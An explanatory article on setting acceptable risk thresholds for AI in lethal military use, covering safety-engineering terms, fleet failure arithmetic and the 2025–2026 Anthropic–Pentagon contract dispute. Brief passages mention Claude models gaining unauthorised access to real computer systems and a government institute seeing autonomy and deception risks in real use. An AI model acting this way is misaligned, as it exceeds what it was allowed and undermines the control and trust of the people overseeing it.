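# Who sets the acceptable risk for unpredictable AI systems in lethal military use

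## What it means to set a risk threshold for a weapon

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will tolerate, measured over a unit such as a flight hour, an attack or a year. Engineers and regulators apply thresholds to nuclear reactors, airliners and munitions. Before armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help to select or attack targets, somebody has to set a threshold for them too, because these systems sometimes behave in ways that neither their developers nor their operators could have foreseen.

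*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the practice of setting risk thresholds to the Cold War, when the first risk analysts of nuclear systems set the levels of risk that engineers still use to judge safety-critical and defence technology. Governments have not agreed on such levels for AI, and the paper calls for democratic deliberation about how much harm is acceptable. The issue became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The department, as the customer, and Anthropic, as the developer, have some claim to set the limit, but so do legislatures, courts and treaty conferences.

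### Hazard, severity, exposure and residual risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. The Department of Defense standard *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to accidental death, injury or damage, and a mishap as the resulting event. The standard remains active in an amended edition, dated September 2023 in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

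An armed drone's image-recognition software might sometimes mistake an ambulance for an army truck. That tendency is the hazard, and a missile striking the ambulance is the mishap. Severity is how bad the mishap would be, probability is how likely it is, and risk combines the two. The Pentagon has four severity categories, from negligible (such as a minor injury with no lost working day, or a loss under $100,000) to catastrophic (such as a death, or a loss of $10 million or more). Its risk matrix gives the same rating, medium, to a catastrophic mishap that engineers rate "improbable" and a negligible one that happens all the time.

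Exposure is the number of occasions on which the mishap could happen. For the drone, it might be the number of vehicles it examines, missiles it fires or hours it spends in the air. Multiplying the probability per occasion by the exposure gives the expected number of mishaps, so the probability alone is not enough to estimate the number of victims.

Once engineers have identified a hazard, they try to remove it or, if they can't, to reduce the risk through redesign, safety devices, warnings and training. Residual risk is what remains after all the planned measures. Risk acceptance is a named authority's formal decision to field the system despite the residual risk. Under the 2012 standard, a risk is "acceptable" when the appropriate authority is willing to accept it without further mitigation. That definition includes no numerical limit. With a threshold, someone sets a figure in advance,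 and the official who later accepts the risk must check the system against it.

Reliability, safety and lawfulness are different properties, though people who argue about military AI often confuse them. A weapon is reliable if it works as its designers intended, safe if it does no unintended harm, and lawful if it and its use comply with the law of war and other applicable law. A missile that sticks on its launch rail is unreliable but may hurt nobody. A drone that hits whatever its software labels a truck, every time, is reliable as a machine but unsafe whenever the label is wrong. A rifle that fires exactly where a soldier aims can be reliable and safe, but using it to murder a prisoner is unlawful.

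The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), separates legal review, which checks whether a weapon complies with the law, from testing, which assesses how well it performs. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" of a model, the term the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, therefore does not specify how often the model may fail.

Reducing the risk from a weapon can also make it less useful. The Pentagon therefore defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and it expressly rules out seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's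 intent allow. Civilian deaths within those limits do not count as failures, so an AI system could have a failure rate of zero and still be used in attacks that kill many civilians.

### Autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition, although none is universally accepted and most of the literature treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

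A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Whether a weapon meets this definition depends on how specific the operator has been. A missile sent against a particular formation of tanks does. But the Pentagon does not accept a type of vehicle as a specific target group, so a missile sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon, even though a human launched it and chose what kind of target it should hit.

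Decision-support software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action, and a person decides what to do with the result. A wrong output therefore harms nobody until someone acts on it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats such software separately from autonomous weapons and argues that a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another.

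How much protection human review gives depends on the reviewer. Suppose the software wrongly nominates one target in a hundred. If reviewing officers catch nine of every ten errors, roughly one attack in a thousand goes wrong. If they approve every nomination, the rate is one in a hundred, the same as if the software fired without review. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, among the common objections to these systems. A threshold for target-recommending software has to cover the software and its reviewers together, since neither one's error rate alone determines how many attacks go wrong.

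Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so stand-alone software that just produces a list of targets can fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid revision, asking in particular about any change that would shorten testing.

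### Why learned models are harder to predict

Conventional weapon software mostly follows explicit rules, such as one that classifies a radar return with a certain speed and heading as an incoming missile. When the software misclassifies something, engineers can usually trace the error to a rule, but they struggle to say how often such errors will occur. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its 2012 standard that estimating how often one piece of software will fail is "difficult at best", and that past records cannot supply the answer. Its engineers therefore grade software by how much control it has over the hardware and how severe a mishap could be.

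Developers train a learned model by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes rules defining an ambulance, so the model's criteria for one are implicit in those numbers. According to Wood and colleagues, military decision-support software has moved from the hand-built decision trees of the 1970s to models trained on data.

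The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that trained systems can produce unpredictable outputs in situations outside their training data. Such situations are common in war, where a system may encounter smoke, wreckage, improvised vehicles or a disguised enemy. A learned model's unpredictability in these conditions is worse than that of a die, because even the odds of each outcome are unknown.

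Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have a far wider range of possible behaviour than a program that only sorts vehicles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that developers grow such models more than they build them (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said that the models do not allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. In August 2026, Fortune quoted Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies such models, as saying it had never seen risks around autonomy and deception show up so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

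Amodei also pointed out that people are no different, since no quality inspector could guarantee that a given person will never behave badly in some particular way. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a guarantee of perfect behaviour, because armies have always relied on soldiers without one. Unlike soldiers, however, ten thousand copies of a model are identical, so they all share the same flaws.

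### One in a million, per what?

Suppose a defence minister asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic behaviour is acceptable in an armed AI system. Nobody can answer without knowing whether that means per decision, per attack, per drone or per year. The main text of the Department of Defense's 2012 standard has the same gap, equating "Improbable" with less than one in a million without saying per what. Only a non-mandatory appendix explains that a frequency is the number of mishaps divided by a specified exposure, such as missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. Each weapons programme must document the numerical definitions it uses, but in practice it has a good deal of choice over them.

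Take a fleet of 10,000 drones, each making 100 decisions a day about whether to attack. Together they make a million decisions a day. If every decision carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure, the expected number of failures is

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 per day.

That is an average, and some days pass without a failure. If failures are independent of one another, the chance of a clean day is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is the rest:

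1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Over a week the expected number rises to seven, and the chance of getting through without a failure drops below 0.1%.

Now attach the same one in a million to a year's operation of the whole fleet. The drones make 365 million decisions in that year. To keep the promise, each decision could carry a failure probability of only about one in 365 trillion. Other units fall in between:

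| One in a million per... | Expected failures across the fleet in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| decision | 365 | practically 100% |
| drone per day | 3.65 | 97% |
| drone per year | 0.01 | 1% |
| whole fleet per year | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 365 million, and an official could truthfully describe either as "one in a million".

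The choice of unit can also make a system look safer. Suppose only one decision in a thousand ends in an attack, and every failure is a wrongful attack. The fleet then carries out 1,000 attacks a day and gets one of them wrong. "One in a million decisions" and "one in a thousand attacks" describe the same drones, and a seller would probably quote the first. "Catastrophic" also needs a definition. A single death qualifies in the Pentagon's categories, whereas people who discuss catastrophic AI risk often mean mass casualties.

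The 63% figure holds only if the systems fail independently, and copies of one AI model do not. An input that fools one copy will tend to fool them all. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one trigger makes many copies fail together.

The same fleet could have the same average failure rate if all its failures came from one trigger, perhaps an unfamiliar paint scheme or a corrupted software update. If the trigger occurred on one day in 10,000 and caused each of the 10,000 drones to carry out one wrongful attack that day, the expected number of failures would still be one per day (10,000 × 1/10,000), and a decision picked at random would still have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. But the fleet would run for 27 years on average without an error and then commit 10,000 in a day. If failures were independent, a day with ten or more errors would occur about once in nine million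 days.

Errors with a common trigger are also much harder to notice in advance. Independent errors at this rate would show up within days, and commanders could ground the drones and look for the fault. With the common trigger, a year-long trial of the entire fleet would have a 96% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The Pentagon's severity scale puts one wrongly struck ambulance and 10,000 simultaneous wrongful attacks in its top category, which starts at one death and has no upper limit. The simultaneous attacks are surely worse than the same number of errors spread over decades, if only because they leave no time to intervene. The Global Challenges Foundation warns of accidental escalation when military AI systems fail, and thousands of wrongful attacks in one day seem more likely to cause it than one a day. A threshold for a fleet of identical systems needs to limit both the average failure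 rate and the probability of many failures at once.

An enemy makes this worse. In its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. Most of these could affect many copies at once, and an enemy will look for them. Once it finds a decoy that works, it can produce the trigger whenever it wants, so the trigger is no longer limited to one day in 10,000.

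### Five jobs inside one decision

The question of who decides the acceptable risk covers five roles that different bodies can hold: measuring the failure rate, setting the threshold, accepting the residual risk, being able to stop the weapon's use, and answering for harm.

Measuring risk requires access to the system and knowledge of how it behaves. In an interview on 28 February 2026, Amodei called Anthropic "a good judge of what our models can do reliably" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). The developer knows its model best, but the Pentagon's testers can try it in something like battlefield conditions, which a software company has little means of doing.

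Measuring a system's failures does not determine how much failure is acceptable. Amodei said in the same interview that current systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which implies a threshold, though he gave no figure. Yet two days earlier he had acknowledged in a company statement that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but again gives no figure. Emil Michael, who holds that post, said in March 2026 that the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, as SecurityWeek reported in *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Field commanders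 also set thresholds. Under mission command, the doctrine most Western militaries profess, leaders state their intent, set the risk threshold and leave the execution to subordinates, according to Hepworth and colleagues. A weapon may therefore have to meet one threshold set by a Pentagon official and another set by the commander who deploys it.

Whoever signs for the system accepts the residual risk. That person may be under pressures, such as a delivery date or a war, that whoever set the threshold did not face. If the office that accepts the risk also measures the failure rate, it has a motive to understate it.

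More people and institutions have the power to stop a weapon's use. An operator can switch it off, a commander can ground a fleet, a developer can decline to supply the next version, a legislature can withhold funding and a court can order a halt. Only the operator has much chance of acting fast enough to interrupt an attack in progress, and these powers are of little use to anyone who does not hear about the weapon's failures.

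The last job, answering for harm, is the easiest to pass to someone else. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California who studies AI, described a "shell game" in which designer, deployer, corporate client and end user each leave the question of responsibility open, Fortune reported. Formally, the Pentagon's own personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI under its AI ethics principles. In the February interview, Amodei worried about scale. He imagined an army of 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group, and asked who would be in a position to say no. At the per-decision rate in the example above, such an army would be expected to produce a thousand failures a day, but eliminating them would not answer his question.

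## The negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms and became a dispute over who judges whether an AI model is reliable enough to control a weapon. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described both positions in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic held that Claude could not yet be used safely in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Lin wrote that this disagreement was a matter of public policy and not for her court to resolve.

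### The contract and its limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, at first through the data-analysis company Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had to follow a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with the model, but Anthropic gave them a less restrictive policy than the public's. By January 2026 the military policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives a detailed history of the talks. But the policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that the law did not yet account for what AI can extract from data the government is already allowed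 to buy.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He said these included planning kinetic strikes, which are attacks using physical force, such as missile strikes or bombings. Fortune also reported a ban on "lethal" and "kinetic" applications. If the terms went that far, Michael had reason to complain, because planning strikes is a large part of what armed forces do.

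In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Michael could still exchange drafts with Anthropic, but any real exception would now have gone against a written order from his superior.

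### Missiles, lasers and drone swarms

Michael made his case with battle scenarios. In one, a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, is heading for the United States and the military has 90 seconds to respond. A human cannot tell the warhead from the decoys in time, but AI could do so and choose a weapon to stop it.

In another scenario, hundreds of drones attack a military base at night while everyone is asleep. There are too many for people to fight off, but a laser aimed by AI could destroy the drones. Michael says Anthropic's team found this interesting and granted an exception.

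He also wants autonomy for American drones. The Republic reported that the Pentagon, to compete with rivals such as China, is trying to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and to underwater vehicles. These machines might attack people, whereas the laser and the missile interceptor would only destroy other machines.

Michael put one of these uses, intercepting a missile in space, at the low end of the risk scale, because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

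The distinction makes sense because how reliable a weapon needs to be depends on what would happen without it and on who is nearby. Suppose a missile would kill 10,000 people if nobody stopped it. Interceptor software that failed half the time would still save 5,000 lives on average, and in orbit there is hardly anyone to hit by mistake. A drone that picks the wrong person in one attack out of 100 is far more reliable, but a commander who ordered 1,000 such attacks in a city should expect ten to hit the wrong person.

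By the same reasoning, the laser is riskier than it looks, because it would have to watch the sky every night, including nights without an attack. If friendly helicopters, drones and airliners passed within range 200 times a day, and the software mistook one in 10,000 for an enemy drone, the laser would fire at about seven friendly aircraft a year (200 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 7.3). Switching it to automatic only once an attack had begun would expose far fewer friendly aircraft, but someone would have to be awake to switch it.

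Michael did not keep to his own distinction. He wrote to Amodei that there is "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He may have meant that the same weapon can often do both jobs, which is true. But his best examples are persuasive largely because they involve a machine shooting at another machine in self-defence. They show that some autonomous weapons would be worth having even if they often failed. They are of little help in deciding whether a model like Claude should choose human targets, which was the case Amodei worried about.

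### What Anthropic disputes

Both sides agree that they discussed the missile-attack scenario in early December 2025, but they disagree about Amodei's answer. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives both versions. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every contract draft it had proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses.

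Michael repeated his version in a sworn declaration, where he dated the meeting to 4 December, and told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. But his retellings vary. On the *All-In* podcast in March, he said that Anthropic had offered an exception for the missile, and The Republic's report of that interview mentions no phone call. In a later podcast, transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), he said two minutes instead of 90 seconds and gave Anthropic's answer as "call me". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

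Perhaps someone from Anthropic spoke loosely about the Pentagon calling to work out an exception, and people in the room, including former soldiers, thought this meant the Pentagon would have to ask permission during an attack. The written drafts matter more than that remark, and nobody seems to dispute that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded to a raid in Venezuela. In early January 2026, US forces captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro, with the help of Palantir software that used Claude. Someone at Anthropic later asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Michael calls this the "trigger point" of the breakdown. He says Anthropic implied that it might withdraw the software, or add a guardrail to block an operation, if it disliked how the military had used Claude. Anthropic says that account is false and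 that it had only routine technical discussions with its partners.

The court record shows that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid. It does not show whether the question was about Claude's performance, the morality of the raid or its legality. If it was about performance, the Pentagon took offence at the kind of enquiry a developer has to make to learn how its model behaves in combat.

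### Why Michael rejected exceptions

Michael brought scenarios to the talks and got exceptions for some of them, but he concluded that negotiating exceptions was the wrong method. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he told Pirate Wires, "nor can I predict the future." If a contract bans autonomous weapons apart from a list of exceptions, the ban covers every situation that nobody thought of. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" allows the use of autonomous weapons in those situations, provided it is legal.

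People who have planned operations around restrictions tend to sympathise. CDR Salamander, a blogger who did such planning at the NATO-led force's headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. In his example, a district has 2,500 allied soldiers, but only 100 come from a country that lets them join combat missions.

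Instead of listing scenarios, the contract could have defined an exception by the properties of an acceptable use: the target is a missile or an unmanned aircraft, no people are nearby, and a human could not react in time. This rule would cover the hypersonic missile and the drone attack, as well as many battles that nobody has imagined. Adding a maximum error rate would make it a risk threshold. Michael's plan to match autonomy to risk would need similar rules, so he seems to have objected more to a supplier writing the rules than to having them. Anthropic's offer to allow missile defence "and similar uses" went some way towards a general rule, although the two sides would probably have disagreed about which uses were similar.

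### The emails and the compromise wording

On 30 June 2026 a court filing made public emails between Michael and Amodei. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) describes weeks of delay over the winter, partly because Amodei had been ill. On 14 January Michael got back in touch, hoping to hear that Anthropic had revised its position.

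The next day Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic wanted. He wrote that they came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This view leaves the developer to judge the model and the military to judge the mission, but a limit on autonomous weapons depends on both judgments.

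Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". In another email he asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses. On 15 February Amodei wrote in an email that some of Anthropic's intent had perhaps got "lost in the back and forth on legal language" (opening lines in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). By then the dispute was public, and an official conceded to the press that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

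The Pentagon told CBS News that it had agreed in principle to both of Anthropic's restrictions. Amodei disputed this in the CBS interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He said the Pentagon had sent wording that appeared to meet his terms but included phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". He had told Michael by email that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

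If Amodei quoted the wording accurately, his objection was sound. A promise to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons unless the Pentagon deems it appropriate leaves the Pentagon to decide when the model is reliable enough, as it would without the promise. The clause might have had some value if it had forced a named official to make that decision and defend it. Even then, it would have set no threshold and given the developer no say.

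The two sides could also have agreed to run Claude only in cloud data centres and never on the drones. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered this technical limit and found it inadequate, although its rival OpenAI relied on it in its Pentagon deal. A model in a Virginia data centre can still make battlefield decisions if its instructions reach the weapons, and the Pentagon is working to move computing power closer to the fighting.

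### The ultimatum and the designation

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

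Amodei refused on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). According to Fortune, Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex".

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

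He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under a law that Congress wrote to address the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems. In the supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Amodei then wrote publicly of "productive conversations", and Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation, as Fortune reported. It is hard to see why Michael was still trying to sign a contract if he really expected sabotage. In August Lin ruled the designation unlawful.

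### Refusing to sell, limiting by contract and training a model to refuse

Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, sell it under a contract that prohibits that use, or train the model to refuse. These options have very different effects during a battle, though people on both sides often spoke as if they were the same.

A supplier's refusal to sell takes effect before the model is used, and the military then buys another model or does without. The refusal limits the military only until it finds another supplier with fewer conditions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, but switching was still difficult in early 2026. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work, and uniformed officers had told Amodei that losing it would set them back by six months, a year or more. By September, however, the Pentagon had moved 90%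 of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

A contractual limit leaves the military in control of the model. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems. It could not see what the Pentagon's staff asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once they had installed it. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon in breach of the contract, the clause would not have affected how the weapon worked. Anthropic might have found out later and complained, sued or declined to supply the next version.

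Only a refusal trained into the model can interrupt an operation without anyone at Anthropic making a decision. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to arrange suitable access. Fortune reported that Anthropic had built its two limits into its models as well as its contracts. But according to the court record, the military limits are purely contractual, although the national-security version of Claude has some of the commercial version's other safeguards.

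The possibility of a trained refusal alarmed Michael after the Venezuela raid. He recalled asking himself what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation and left people at risk, as Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. The danger is real, and it comes from the same unpredictability that worried Amodei. Nobody can list in advance every request that a learned model will refuse or every vehicle that it will misidentify.

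Removing the contractual limit would not have solved this problem. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". According to AIChief, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, stated in a declaration that the Pentagon never raised in the talks the possibility of Anthropic disabling or changing Claude during an operation.

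The practical precautions are to test each version of a model before using it and to have a second model ready. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each version of Claude, and Michael, who said "I need redundancy," was looking for other suppliers.

### The case for letting the developer decide

Amodei's reliability argument starts from what he calls the "basic unpredictability" of AI models, an unsolved technical problem. In a fully autonomous weapon, no human can catch a mistake, so the weapon may shoot a civilian or a soldier on its own side. On his argument, a developer that knows this should not sell the model for that use.

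Amodei accepted that the United States might need autonomous weapons if its adversaries had them. Anthropic offered to research the weapons' reliability jointly with the Pentagon and to build prototypes in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. According to Amodei, the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning.

Later events support him on unpredictability. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They also show that a developer has limited ability to foresee what its models will do, which is a reason for caution but also for not making the developer the only judge of acceptable risk.

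Anthropic's right not to sell is the least disputed part of the case. Amodei said that a private company can choose what it sells and that the government can go to a competitor. Lin noted that everyone agreed the Pentagon could drop Claude. A company has a good reason not to sell a product that it expects to kill the wrong people, whoever the customer is.

A developer that knows its model well may still know little about the weapon. A weapon built around Claude would also have sensors, conventional software, limits on where it could fire and perhaps a second model to check the first, and any of these could change the failure rate. Anthropic had little information about them, since it could not even see the Pentagon's prompts. Amodei gave no error rate, which joint research might have produced, so outsiders could not check whether Claude was as unreliable as he said.

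Anthropic's incentives may also make it too cautious. The company would suffer if Claude killed a family in an autonomous attack, but hardly anyone would blame it if a base burned because the base had no laser. Michael suspected commercial motives and accused Anthropic of leaking details of the talks to recruit researchers from OpenAI and win customers who dislike Trump. He had a financial interest of his own, since disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, according to The Next Web.

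### The case for letting the military decide

Citizens can vote out a government that uses force badly, but not the chief executive of a software company. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* warns that if every defence contractor applied its own moral code to the use of its products, one might refuse to support a war and another a surveillance operation, and the state's ability to act would be divided among them. This objection would hold even if Anthropic's limits were wise, because another company's might not be.

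A threshold that counts only wrongful attacks leaves out the soldiers who die because a defence did not work in time. The military is better placed than a supplier to weigh these two risks, since it knows the threat, the alternatives and the people in danger. A commander who suspects that a tool may stop working must also plan to do without it, which takes time and equipment even if the tool never fails.

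Michael worried about bias as well as refusals. According to Semafor, he said he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, because Anthropic's policy preferences might affect the designs. He gave no example of this. The Pentagon can test the model for such bias, but a subtle bias might be as hard to find as any other rare fault.

The democratic argument establishes who may accept a risk, but not how large the risk is. An elected government can decide to field a weapon that kills the wrong person once in 1,000 attacks, but its authority does not help it find out whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 50. Voters can hold the government to account only for what they hear about, and much of the military's use of AI is secret.

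### Boeing's aircraft and Anthropic's model

Michael said of his talks with Anthropic that the military decides where to fly the planes it buys from Boeing or Lockheed. "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to," he said. The CBS interviewer put the same comparison to Amodei, who replied that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, while the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months. The interviewer objected that aerospace companies innovate too.

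Amodei could have answered better by pointing out that Boeing tells the air force how fast an aircraft can go, how much it can carry and in what conditions it becomes dangerous, even though it doesn't tell the air force where to fly. This is not usually seen as a veto over military operations. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was, at least in part, a similar warning about what its product could safely do. Its limit on surveillance was closer to a restriction on what the military could choose to do with the product.

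The comparison still favours the Pentagon in one respect, because the US armed services certify their own aircraft. They rely heavily on the manufacturer's data, but they make the final decision and can accept extra risk in an emergency. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its warning to be binding. Boeing also supports its limits with measurements that the customer can check. If Anthropic had supplied comparable figures for Claude, the Pentagon would have found Anthropic's advice harder to dismiss, but would still have had no obvious reason to let the company enforce it.

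### Do militaries want reliable weapons more than anyone?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues that the military wants weapons that work more than anyone else does. Soldiers have to stand next to them, and a commander whose drones attack the wrong target has wasted the drones and may lose the battle. If he is right, the Pentagon doesn't need a software company to make it care about reliability.

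This argument is strong for failures that soldiers notice and suffer from. It is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians, whose deaths may hurt an armed force much less than those of its own troops. It is also weaker for rare failures. In the earlier example of a drone fleet with a flaw triggered on one day in 10,000, an officer would have a 93% chance of completing a two-year posting without seeing the flaw, and would then reasonably report that the drones worked well.

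A military that fears falling behind may also accept a failure rate it would reject in peacetime if that gets it a weapon sooner. Michael wanted a partner for autonomous weapons partly because China might build them. Accepting a higher failure rate can be the right decision, but Horowitz's argument then no longer shows that the rate will be low.

### Was the Pentagon asking for autonomous weapons at all?

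On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post (reproduced in Finviz, 2026) that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", and said the story that it did was fake. If he was right, Anthropic gave up a contract to prevent something nobody had planned. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, nobody in the military had yet run into either of Anthropic's limits.

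The objection also applies to the Pentagon, which would have given up little by accepting a ban on something it did not want. Michael answered that he was negotiating for the future. He said autonomous weapons would be real someday and the military was starting to see early versions. He made fairly clear to Pirate Wires that the Pentagon wanted the capability, for instance in Golden Dome, Trump's planned, partly space-based missile shield.

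Parnell and Michael may have been using different definitions. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons can include weapons that a person launches and supervises, so Parnell's assurance did not rule them out. Amodei's objection, to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", also covered less than the Pentagon's definition. Parnell's and Amodei's stated positions were quite close, but Parnell's post was not a contract, and the next spokesman could take a different view.

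The remaining question was when such weapons would be ready. Michael wanted the Pentagon to decide that for itself, while Amodei wanted Anthropic's agreement to be required until the technology and its oversight had improved. In their public accounts of the talks, neither of them named an error rate at which Claude would be good enough, so no test result could have settled the argument.

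## The contracts and court rulings that followed

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic on 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for classified military work. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused and relied on other means to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and by the end of September two courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could exclude the company.

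### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025 to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, many heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. By September 2026 the government had released a contract with OpenAI for classified networks, but no such contract with the other three companies.

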